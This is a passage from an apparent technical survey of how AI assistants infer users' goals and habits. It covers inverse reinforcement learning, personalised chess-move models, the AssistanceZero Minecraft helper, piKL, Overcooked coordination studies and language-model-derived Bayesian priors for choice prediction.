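Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\phi(\tau_i)$ is the list of feature totals in recording $\tau_i$. $J^*(\theta)$ is the highest expected total any policy could reach with those weights, counting a bonus for randomness. The method therefore looks for the weights under which the person's recorded behaviour falls least short of the best possible.

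They prove that when every action has a predictable effect, this is the same as choosing the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable, the method that gave 4.2 in the dark-room example. They also prove that any clone's policy is the best response to some reward, namely one proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the clone gives each action. The advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over cloning therefore comes from allowing only rewards of a simple form, not from a cleverer way of fitting the data, and it disappears if that form is wrong.

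An assistant can learn quickly from demonstrations if its model of the user has the right form. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the error in the predicted behaviour shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, while earlier guarantees gave $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore reduce the error about tenfold instead of about threefold.

For an assistant, the main attraction of learning weights on features is that nobody has to write a complete list of goals. A designer who supplies features for doors, dark rooms and each kind of object has allowed for a user who wants gold, dislikes the dark and will pick up wood on the way. But the designer does need a complete list of features. If smell were missing from the list and the user avoided a dark room because it smelled bad, the assistant would put the weight on darkness and wrongly predict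 that the user would avoid dark rooms that smelled fine.

Searching for the best weights also takes more computation, because the grid has to be solved again every time the weights change, whereas Fern and colleagues solve it once for each of three goals. Keeping a probability for every combination of weights is impractical with more than a few features, since ten weights with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations. The method also assumes near-rational behaviour and can't fully separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

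The assistant still has to infer the user's goal in each episode. A dislike of dark rooms lasts for years, so the assistant can learn it from many trips. But it may have to infer whether the user wants gold or wood today from only one or two steps, and a short list of likely goals helps when there is so little evidence.

### What each method needs at the start

The methods differ most in what they can do before the user has provided much data.

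| Method | Data needed from people | Prediction in states missing from the data | Knowledge of the task needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | repeated visits to each state under each goal | none | none |
| Behaviour cloning | enough examples to cover the kinds of state that occur | a guess from similar states | none, beyond a good description of the state |
| Cloning with corrections | demonstrations, then answers about states the clone reaches | accurate once someone has corrected the clone in similar states | a way to let the clone act |
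| Inverse reinforcement learning | a few demonstrations, if the features are few and correct | planned from the inferred reward | effects of actions, and a list of features |
| Boltzmann starting model | none | planned from the given reward | effects of actions, rewards and a list of goals |

Methods that require more knowledge of the task generally need less data. That knowledge is easy to get for a new assistant in a folder tree or a small grid, which favours planning. Cloning is more attractive where nobody can write down the effects of actions or solve the resulting task, but a clone trained only on a new user's data will be as slow to start as the old email program.

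### Imitating one person from a few games

Most tests of how much data it takes to imitate an individual have used chess players, because online sites hold billions of their games. The players all have the same goal, so these tests measure how well a model predicts actions, not how well it infers goals.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, started from Maia, a neural network that predicts the moves of typical players at a given level. They trained it further on the games of each of 400 players, and these personal versions predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of their players' moves than the best general version did. That is close to Maia's lead over conventional chess engines, which look for the best move rather than imitate people. Planning alone therefore came within a few points of a model trained on millions of human games.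 This is better than one would expect when so many players are far from rational, though an engine's single best move doesn't show which mistakes a beginner is likely to make.

Personal training only worked for people who had played a great deal:

| Games by the player | General model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

A personal model trained on 1,000 games was worse than no personal model, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the data. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of players on the site Lichess have played that many.

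Maia4All needs only 20 games from a new player. It first trains a general model on a varied set of *prototypes*, players with long records, and gives each prototype a list of numbers that describes their style. A second network compares the new player's moves with those of the prototypes and gives the new player a weighted average of the most similar prototypes' lists. Further training then adjusts only the new player's list. The table shows the share of moves each method predicted.

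| Method | 20 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| General model, adjusted directly to the player | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Trained on prototypes, starting from the player's rating | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Trained on prototypes, starting from similar players | 53.2% | 53.7% |

Twenty games from a player give most of the benefit that 500 do. Adjusting the whole model, rather than only the parameters specific to that player, made predictions slightly worse with 20 games and slightly better with 500, so when data is limited it is better to adjust only a few parameters.

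At Tang and colleagues' rate, twenty games still take four hours. They contain about 800 decisions, more than a student made in a whole session in the grid of rooms. The method also relies on other people's records, and *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that each prototype requires around 2,500 games.

The same work criticises the usual measure, the share of moves that a model predicts exactly, because people don't always make the same move in the same position. The model's probabilities also matter to an assistant that infers goals, because it uses them in Bayes' rule. Maia4All improves these probabilities only slightly. With 20 games, the typical probability it gives to the move the player made rises from about 22% to 23%.

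*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) models 47,864 chess players with one network. Each player has a *style vector*, a list of 256 numbers that determines how strongly the network uses each of its shared components. Using these vectors raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 54.4% to 59.0%, but these players had about 5,100 games each on average. For new players, a style vector fitted to 100 games was enough to recognise 88% of them among 10,000 candidates. In Rocket League, a football game played with cars, style vectors based on 100 five-minute games per player raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%.

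A model can recognise a person reliably and still predict their next move only slightly better than a general model can. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) built models of eight leading grandmasters by two methods, and with both, each player's own model fitted their games better than the other seven did. Yet compared with a general model of elite players, the personal model raised the typical probability of the real move by less than 1%. Over 40 moves, such small advantages multiply to a factor of between 1.3 and 1.4, and over a hundred games they leave little doubt about who was playing. An assistant that has to act after two or three clicks has too few observations for these advantages to accumulate.

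People's mistakes are as personal as their good moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified 98.3% of their 400 chess players from all the moves in 100 games, and 98.9% from serious mistakes alone. If people erred at random, as the Boltzmann policy assumes, their mistakes would reveal much less about who made them.

Much of a player's individuality lies in situations that recur. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues ignored the first 30 moves of each game, counting both players' moves, the accuracy of identifying players from 100 games fell to 55%. Opening positions recur from game to game, much as the first few folders do in every search, and an assistant can learn a user's habits in such situations just by counting how often the user makes each choice.

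## Can a few demonstrations be combined with planning?

Cloning one person's behaviour takes far more data than a new user can provide, while a model that only plans misses people's habits and mistakes. A designer can combine the two methods by recording a few people, cloning their behaviour and then using planning to correct the clone. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this with recordings of only five people, for an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft.

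The user sees the finished house as a transparent outline, but the assistant does not. The building site is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten types of block, including air. This allows about $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas the folder search had 226 goals. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly usually loses one. By the break-even rule, the assistant should place a block only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

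### Predicting the goal separately from choosing an action

No assistant can store a probability for each of $10^{400}$ houses, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network that takes in everything the user and assistant have done so far and produces four outputs.

| Output | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Policy | a probability for each action the assistant could take, which guides the search |
| Value | the total reward to expect from here on |
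| Goal prediction | a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house |
| User prediction | a probability for each action the user could take next |

The goal prediction is only 11,000 numbers, ten for each of the 1,100 locations, and it leaves out how the locations depend on each other. If a house is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network gives stone a 50% probability everywhere, which would also fit a random mixture. This does little harm, because the reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs in that location. Once the user places a stone block, the network can predict stone for the rest.

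The assistant chooses its actions by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and focuses on the promising ones. In each simulated step, the search picks an action for the assistant and samples the user's response from the user prediction. It then adds both to the history and uses the network to predict the goal again. The reward for the step is an average over the predicted goals, and the value output estimates the reward after the last simulated step. This resembles Fern and colleagues' sparse sampling, with a trained network in place of Bayes' rule. Because the goal prediction changes during the simulation, the search can account for what an action would reveal about the user's goal, which the QMDP heuristic cannot do.

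Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard method, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. PPO had to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions from the same reward. That reward was noisy, because it included points for the user's own blocks and because even a sensible guess by the assistant sometimes lost a point. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero gets a much clearer signal for its goal prediction, because the training program can compare its predictions with the right block for every location.

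In tests with a cloned user, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%. The user's own actions fell from 200 without help to 191 with PPO and 158 with AssistanceZero. Training PPO to also predict the house did not improve its best result, so the prediction seems to help mainly when the assistant can plan with it. Once trained, AssistanceZero did equally well when it chose actions from its policy output alone, without search.

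*NOPA*, the household helper with a related model, combines learning and planning in another way. Its tasks have 661 possible goals, such as setting a table for three. A neural network proposes 20 of them, and a planner works out what the user would do next under each. The helper discards a goal when the user does something that isn't in the plan for it. This can rule out the right goal, as a zero probability would, but the network proposes new goals when none are left, so the helper can recover. Checking the proposed goals with the planner made the help considerably more effective. Keeping several goals instead of only the most likely one helped most when the network had learned from 300 simulated demonstrations rather than 6,000.

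### Correcting a clone by planning

AssistanceZero also needs a user to practise with, and training takes about 8 million simulated steps, far more than any person could play. For this, Laidlaw and colleagues used *piKL*, a method that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed for board games. It looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward without straying far from the clone's policy $\tau$. In a given state, it maximises

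$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for differing from the clone. Setting the derivative for each action to the same constant, so that the probabilities still sum to one, gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,\exp(Q(a)/\lambda)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all actions. With a very large $\lambda$, the result is the clone itself. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, it becomes a planner that always takes the best action. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) uses the same rule for a different purpose, to keep a planner away from decisions that its data hardly cover.

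For example, take the centre square of the grid of rooms, with the gold two squares north and one east. Suppose a clone trained on a few recordings gives the probabilities in the second row.

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value for gold | −3 | −3 | −5 | −5 |
| Clone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| piKL, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| piKL, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
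| Boltzmann policy, $K = 1$ | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The clone steps away from the gold 30% of the time, and planning with $\lambda = 1$ reduces that to about 5%. North remains six times as likely as east because the two have the same Q-value. The resulting policy therefore keeps the habit of going north first, which a Boltzmann policy can't predict. If the clone gave all four actions the same probability, piKL would be a Boltzmann policy with $K = 1/\lambda$.

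Fern and colleagues also combine planning with observed behaviour, but their assistant starts from a near-rational model of the user and corrects it with observations, whereas piKL uses planning to correct a clone of observed behaviour. Each observation reduces the starting model's weight in the Dirichlet update, but planning has the same influence in piKL however good the clone becomes. If people go west 20% of the time, perhaps to avoid a dark room, piKL with $\lambda = 1$ will still predict 4% after a million recordings. A designer with more data should therefore use a larger $\lambda$.

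Planning can also make predictions more accurate when the clone fails to look ahead as people do. Jacob and colleagues added a small amount of search to Maia, a network that imitates chess players. Its accuracy in predicting moves rose only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated about 1,100, but from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated about 1,900. Stronger players probably plan further ahead, so planning explains more of what they do. In Go, accuracy for professional players rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. In both games, with some search settings, the clone with search predicted people's moves better than the clone alone and won more than 90% of games against it.

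In Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, the best balance matched the clone's accuracy and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the clone. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) varies $\lambda$ to represent people of different skill, then trains an assistant to work with all of them.

### Eight models of the same people

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 house-building episodes. In half of them, the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They made three clones: one from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes and one from both. Adding planning to each clone gave three piKL models. Two other models used no recordings and learned only to maximise reward, one by PPO and the other by AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search.

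The table shows how well each model predicted people's actions and how much of a house it built alone. *Cross-entropy* is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower is better.

| User model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with help | Built after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
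| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Clone, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
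| Real people | – | – | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the clone typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. AlphaZero typically gave it about one in 940, and PPO about one in 200,000. The game has just over 20,000 actions, so choosing uniformly at random would have had a cross-entropy of about 10, which is better than PPO's.

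PPO's poor score mainly shows that its predictions were much too confident, rather than that near-rational models are a bad starting point. The version of PPO used here approximates a Boltzmann policy, and a Boltzmann policy with $K = 0$, which chooses at random, would also have beaten it. A smaller $K$ would have predicted people better, though it could not have captured their habits in moving around and choosing what to build next.

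The clones, by contrast, predicted single actions well, but their small errors compounded, and after three minutes they had built only about a third as much as people had. The piKL models built at nearly the same pace as people and predicted their actions almost as well as the clones did.

Matching the recordings to the situation made little difference. The clone trained on assisted people predicted assisted people slightly better than the solo clone did (2.06 against 2.15, where lower is better), and the solo clone had an even smaller advantage with people working alone. With only nine episodes of each kind, combining them to double the training data helped more in both situations than using only the matching kind. Recordings with an assistant may still be worth collecting, since the clone trained on them built 71% of the house in 20 minutes, compared with 58% for the solo clone.

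Planning made predictions worse, especially for people working with an assistant. It raised the combined model's cross-entropy by 0.21 for them and by 0.09 for people working alone. One likely reason is that the planner assumed the other player would do nothing, so it could not predict that a user would leave the roof to the assistant.

To help the clones learn from so little data, Laidlaw and colleagues made extra training examples by randomly swapping the block types in each recorded state, so that a person placing a stone block also became an example of placing a wooden one. Without these examples, the combined clone's cross-entropy for people alone rose from 1.89 to 2.41. Removing the network's memory of earlier steps raised it from 1.89 to 2.13, so people's actions evidently depend on more than the current state and the goal, contrary to the usual assumption in a hidden-goal MDP.

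The strength of planning needed tuning as well. In the tree-search version of piKL, a setting called $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ plays the role of $\lambda$.

| $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with help | Built after 3 min | 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 39% | 82% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 21% | 65% |
| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% |

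Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 because it matched people's pace fairly well without predicting their actions much worse. The search gave a probability of zero to actions it never tried, so they removed these zeros by using a formula for the probabilities that the search would approach if it ran forever.

They then trained an assistant with each of the eight user models and tested it with all eight. Overall, the piKL models produced the best assistants and the two reward-only models the worst. This is better evidence for piKL than the prediction scores, which slightly favour the clones. An assistant trains with its user model for whole episodes, so if the model works at an unrealistic pace, the assistant practises in situations that real users seldom create.

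### Did the assistant help real people?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the assistant with two that learned by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 episodes generated by the combined clone with the plan of the house removed. It acted when confident, much as autocomplete does. The second started from the first and was then trained further (*fine-tuned*) to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. The table shows the results with the combined piKL model as the user.

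| Assistant | House completed | User's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the user 27% of their actions, while the other two saved about 2%. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to imitate, so its result doesn't show how well imitation could work with thousands. AssistanceZero had no recordings of expert help. It learned how to help by practising with the user model, which is why a few recordings of users can be so useful.

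Sixteen people then built a house five times each. The first was for practice, and they built the other four alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero showed several behaviours that nobody had programmed. For example, when it built a wall too high and the user broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

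These results come from a small number of people playing one game, Minecraft, and four of the five people recorded had played it before. The users did not choose their own houses, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. A user who wanted something unlike a house would probably get much less help. Everyone built the same house repeatedly, though varying the order of the assistants should have spread the benefit of practice evenly across them.

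More importantly for a new user, the user model was fixed before anyone met the assistant. The assistant's memory lets it respond to what a user does during an episode, but it has no equivalent of the Dirichlet update, which would carry knowledge of the user's habits over to the next house. In the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the assistant keeps learning from round to round, but nobody has combined such learning with a task of this size. piKL could in principle be refitted to each user, but the assistant would then have to practise with the new model before it could benefit.

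### Practising with a cloned cook

The idea of training an assistant with a clone came from earlier work on Overcooked, a soup-making game in which both players know the goal. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to make a clone of the players and the other half to make a second clone for testing.

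The usual alternative was *self-play*, in which a program practises with a copy of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help, but in a cooperative game such a mistake hurts both players. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for instance, programs trained by self-play relied on their partner going round in a particular direction. When a person went the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave in. An assistant trained with the clone could either set the direction or follow the person's.

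With 60 real users, the assistant trained with the clone did better in three of the five kitchens than those trained by self-play or with a group of other programs. In the other two, it did about as well as the better of those assistants. Its advantage was smaller than with the test clone, partly because people learned to work around a partner that didn't adapt to them. The assistant also gained less in the two kitchens where the clone performed poorly.

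Planning with the clone was more sensitive to errors in the clone than practising with it. Carroll and colleagues gave a planner the first clone as its user model, then paired the planner with the second clone, and the pair got stuck in loops. To make planning practical, the researchers had made each clone always take the same action in a given state. Such a user model gives every other action a probability of zero, so the planner can keep waiting for an action that its partner never takes.

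### Simulated partners instead of recordings

Recording people takes time, and a clone imitates only the kinds of people in the recordings. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) replaced the clone with a varied group of simulated partners. Its method, *fictitious co-play*, first trains 32 programs separately by self-play and saves a version of each from before training, the middle of training and the end. An assistant then practises with all 96 versions.

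Separate training produces different conventions, such as which way to walk round a counter, and the saved versions provide different levels of skill. Without the earlier, less skilled versions, the assistant did much worse, evidently because it hadn't learned to do the work a beginner leaves undone. With a partner trained to imitate humans, the pair delivered 10.6 soups per episode on average, but only 4.7 when the assistant had practised with fully trained partners alone. With a partner that acted at random, deliveries fell from 8.6 to 1.0.

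In a study with 114 people, this assistant scored higher than one trained with a clone, and people preferred it. The clone had learned from half of the five games recorded for each kitchen, less than a third of what Carroll and colleagues used. More recordings might have narrowed the gap, though Strouse and colleagues report results comparable to the earlier ones.

This seems to conflict with the Minecraft results, where models that learned only from reward produced the worst assistants, but the setups differed in two ways. Laidlaw and colleagues trained each assistant with a single, highly skilled model of this kind, not with a group that included beginners. Their assistant also had to infer the goal from the user's actions, which makes unrealistic behaviour more misleading. No one has tested whether a varied group of simulated builders would do as well as piKL.

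Simulated partners can differ in skill but share the same preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An assistant trained by fictitious co-play added onions to the person's tomato soup, which made it worthless. The remedy is to train with partners who have different tastes, even tastes that lower the score. Training can also include partners that follow deliberately different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tested an assistant trained this way, and in the ring-shaped kitchen they scored higher with it than people did with an expert human partner.

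Researchers are still looking for useful kinds of variety in training partners. *PopGen* (2026) tests assistants with partners who do only part of the job. When the partner served soup but never fetched an onion, an assistant trained by self-play did almost nothing all game. When the partner filled the pot but never started it, the same assistant fetched a dish about 22 times per episode and served no soup. An assistant trained with *PopGen*'s more varied partners brought about five onions to the pot when its partner fetched none, but still served less than one soup per episode when its partner never started the pot. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains an assistant with a range of deliberately imperfect partners. In tests with 40 people, that assistant had fewer collisions per soup delivered. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) extends the tests to teams of three.

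Most of these assistants trained in the same kitchen they later worked in. Carroll and colleagues had suspected that training in many kitchens would force programs to learn more general ways of cooperating. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners. They trained the assistant to predict the state of the game one step later, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens it had never seen, the assistant scored higher than five others, four of which had trained in those kitchens. The fifth had trained by self-play in many kitchens, so varying the kitchens alone was not enough to match the new assistant's score.

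The assistant also adjusted to its partner's skill during a game. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to fill the other. With a beginner, it completed one pot first so that at least one soup would cook. Its estimate of skill roughly matched how much experience people said they had. Zhang and colleagues found that this estimate captured a partner's general level better than their particular intentions. They did not test an assistant trained with cloned people, so the study doesn't show how much a few recordings would add to such varied practice.

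## Can data from other people or a language model supply the starting model?

A new assistant has no records of its user, but other people have often done the same kind of task. The email program of 1994, which needed about 40 examples when it worked alone, could also get advice from the programs of more experienced users. In *Collaborative Interface Agents*, Lashkari, Metral and Maes tested this on the real mail of two graduate students, called Calvin and Hobbes, who each handled about 100 messages over three days. With advice from Hobbes's experienced program, Calvin's new one made accurate and confident suggestions as soon as it was running.

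Both students moved messages from a music mailing list into a folder to read later, so Hobbes's program could advise Calvin's well on those messages. But Hobbes deleted mail addressed to him personally after reading it, whereas Calvin filed it, so a program that copied Hobbes in everything would have deleted Calvin's personal mail.

To guard against this, each program kept a separate trust score for every other program on each class of message. The score rose when the other program correctly predicted what the user did and fell when it was wrong, and it changed more when the prediction was more confident. But the score could only change after Calvin had acted, so a program had to accept another's first piece of advice on any class of message without evidence that it was reliable.

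### Starting from the average user

Any one person may be unusual, so a *population prior* draws on many people. The designer fits a distribution to the behaviour of earlier users, starts the model of each new user at the centre of that distribution, and gradually gives more weight to the new user's own actions. The standard tool is a *hierarchical Bayes model*, which estimates each earlier user's habits and the distribution of those habits together. This keeps the designer from mistaking chance variation in a short record for a real difference between people.

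Such data can supply a number that Fern and colleagues' designer would otherwise have to guess, the strength $\alpha_0$ of the starting model. Suppose that earlier users in the grid of rooms began 60% of their trips to the gold by going north and the rest by going east. How far the assistant should rely on that average depends on how much people differ. If $m$ is the average share of trips north and each user's own share follows a Dirichlet distribution, the standard deviation between users is

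$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha_0+1}}$$

The table turns this around to find $\alpha_0$, and then shows what the assistant expects of a new user who has gone east twice.

| Standard deviation between users | $\alpha_0$ | Probability of north after two trips east |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Two trips hardly change the prediction when everyone behaves in much the same way, but when most people nearly always go one way or nearly always the other, two trips are almost enough to tell which kind of user this is.

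The same method works for preferences. Let $\beta_i$ be the list of weights that user $i$ gives to the features of an option, such as its price or how long it takes. The population prior is then

$$\beta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

where $\mu$ is the average list and $\Sigma$ describes both how much people vary and which preferences tend to go together. Suppose that dislike of dark rooms and dislike of cold rooms have a correlation of 0.6. If the assistant learns that a user's dislike of the dark is two standard deviations above average, it can raise its estimate of their dislike of the cold by 1.2, although it has never seen them near a cold room. Fern and colleagues' separate counts can't do this.

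### When the average misleads

A strong population prior, like any starting model with a large $\alpha_0$, adapts slowly to an unusual user. The population average can also be a poor fit for everyone. If half of all users want short answers and half want long ones, a normal distribution fitted to their preferences is centred on medium-length answers, which suit neither group. A model with several types of user avoids this problem, as long as the designer has enough data to identify the types.

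Suitable data from other people often don't exist. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) point out in *Agentic-Priors* that old records help only if the earlier users had similar preferences and faced a comparable task, with options described by the same features. A company launching a new kind of product has no such records. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore get the starting model from a language model, whose training text includes a great deal about how people choose.

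### Turning a language model's answers into a prior

Their method applies to choices between listed options, such as a train, a car and a proposed high-speed line called Swissmetro. It assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann rule with $K = 1$ and that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The assistant has to learn the user's weights.

The weights have no natural units, so asking a language model for them directly is unreliable. Arcanjo and colleagues instead ask it for amounts of money, and one prompt per user is enough. For example, they might describe a commuter by age, income and class of travel, then ask how many Swiss francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much more she would pay for the train than for Swissmetro if both took the same time and cost the same.

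A formula converts the answers into weights. The weight for price is fixed at −1, and if the traveller would pay $V$ francs to save an hour, the weight for travel time is

$$\beta_{\text{time}} = -\frac{V}{60}\cdot\frac{s_{\text{time}}}{s_{\text{price}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{time}}$ and $s_{\text{price}}$ are the standard deviations of travel time, in minutes, and of price across all the options. Suppose these are 60 minutes and 50 francs, and the language model's answer is 30 francs an hour. The weight for time is then −0.6. A train that takes an hour longer than the alternative but is 25 francs cheaper loses 0.6 for time and gains 0.5 for price. It is worse by 0.1 overall, so the traveller takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{0.1})$, or 48%.

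Where money makes no sense as a unit, the language model rates each feature from −100 to 100. In both cases, the resulting weights become the centre of a normal distribution, and Bayes' rule updates that distribution after each choice the user makes.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven collections of choices by real people. Six come from surveys with hypothetical options, and the seventh, from London, records actual trips. The table shows how often each starting model predicted the choices of 100 test users without any data on their earlier choices. The uninformed prior has all its weights centred on zero. The population prior comes from every other respondent in the same collection, between 284 and 1,204 people depending on the collection.

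| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, task and user's profile | Population prior with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| Everyday trips in London | 22% | 47% | 62% | 78% |
| New cars, US | 34% | 57% | 52% | 64% |
| New cars, China | 36% | 45% | 44% | 50% |
| Petrol or electric car | 49% | 56% | 54% | 66% |
| Beer | 35% | 41% | 48% | 54% |
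| Credit cards | 51% | 66% | 63% | 75% |

When the language model was given the user's profile, its prior was between 5 and 40 percentage points more accurate than the uninformed one. The two largest gains, for Swiss travel and London, are overstated because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 35% of the time for Swiss travel and 25% for London. Compared with guessing, the gains are about 27 and 37 points, which is still a lot for a single prompt.

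The profile itself clearly improved predictions for Swiss travel, London trips and beer. It made no significant difference elsewhere, except for credit cards, where it made predictions three points worse. A language model can predict that people dislike high interest rates, but a customer's age and income don't reveal much about which card they will pick. Most of the benefit came from the task description, which is also the source of Fern and colleagues' starting model.

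When the same language model was given the same profile but predicted the choices directly, without the weights, it was never significantly more accurate and was up to 18 points less accurate. Adding the user's earlier choices to the prompt didn't change this, so it seems better to use the language model once, for the starting point, and then use Bayes' rule to learn from the user's choices. Another method, AutoElicit, prompts a language model 100 times for the weights and their uncertainty. It was less accurate on three collections and more accurate on one, Swiss travel.

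### How many people is a language model worth?

Arcanjo and colleagues fitted population priors to surveys of increasing size and recorded how many people they had to survey before these priors overtook the language model's. Their main measure was log-loss, the cross-entropy used to compare the Minecraft user models, which also penalises confident mistakes. By that measure, it took about 6 people for cars in China, 7 for cars in the US, 10 for Swiss travel, 12 for credit cards, 18 each for London trips and electric cars, and 38 for beer. By accuracy alone, it took about 65 people for beer and no more than about six for everything else.

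A team that can survey 50 people about the task should therefore usually do that instead of using a language model. The language model is useful for the first few users of something new, when even a small survey would delay the launch or nobody yet knows whom to ask.

The user's own choices also soon reduce the advantage. For London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after one observed choice, though not in log-loss. For Swiss travel, cars in the US and credit cards, a lead of two to four points remained after the last choice that every test user had made, which was between the sixth and the twelfth.

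Arcanjo and colleagues also swapped parts between the two kinds of prior to find out what the language model's version lacked. Before any choices, giving the language model's prior the population's $\Sigma$ changed its accuracy by at most two points, so the population prior's early lead came from a better centre. After 11 credit-card choices, the language model's prior was right 70.9% of the time by itself and 77.5% with the population's $\Sigma$, close to the full population prior's 77.9%, so the centre hardly mattered by then. The population data were still useful because they showed which preferences go together, so the assistant could learn about several weights from each choice.

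The main tests used Qwen3-32B, a language model small enough to run cheaply. Six of seven other models with between 8 and 31 billion parameters were similarly accurate, while the seventh output implausibly large sums of money. Arcanjo and colleagues didn't test the largest current models, which might make better guesses about individuals.

### A language model is too sure of its guesses

A starting model needs a strength as well as a centre. Arcanjo and colleagues tried to get the strength from the language model too, by asking it for a plausible range for each amount. The ranges were far too narrow, and the researchers had to multiply the implied standard deviations by about 16 before the model learned as fast as it did from a prior that gave every weight a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results for Swiss travel.

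| Spread of the prior | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 6 choices | Log-loss at the start | Log-loss after 6 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges as stated | 66.5% | 70.1% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Ranges 4 times wider | 65.7% | 72.9% | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Ranges 16 times wider | 54.7% | 72.8% | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 62.5% | 72.4% | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The narrow prior did no harm on the first day, and the error showed only when the model failed to learn. By the formula for the spread between users, making the standard deviation 16 times smaller multiplies $\alpha_0 + 1$ by 256. An assistant that should give its starting model a pseudo-count of ten imaginary visits would instead give it about 2,800, and no user would ever provide enough observations to correct it.

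Asking the language model the same question eight times and using the spread of its answers to set the prior was no better. The prior was again too narrow to learn from. This is because the answers vary with the wording and with chance, and a model that gives the same answer each time may still be wrong about the user.

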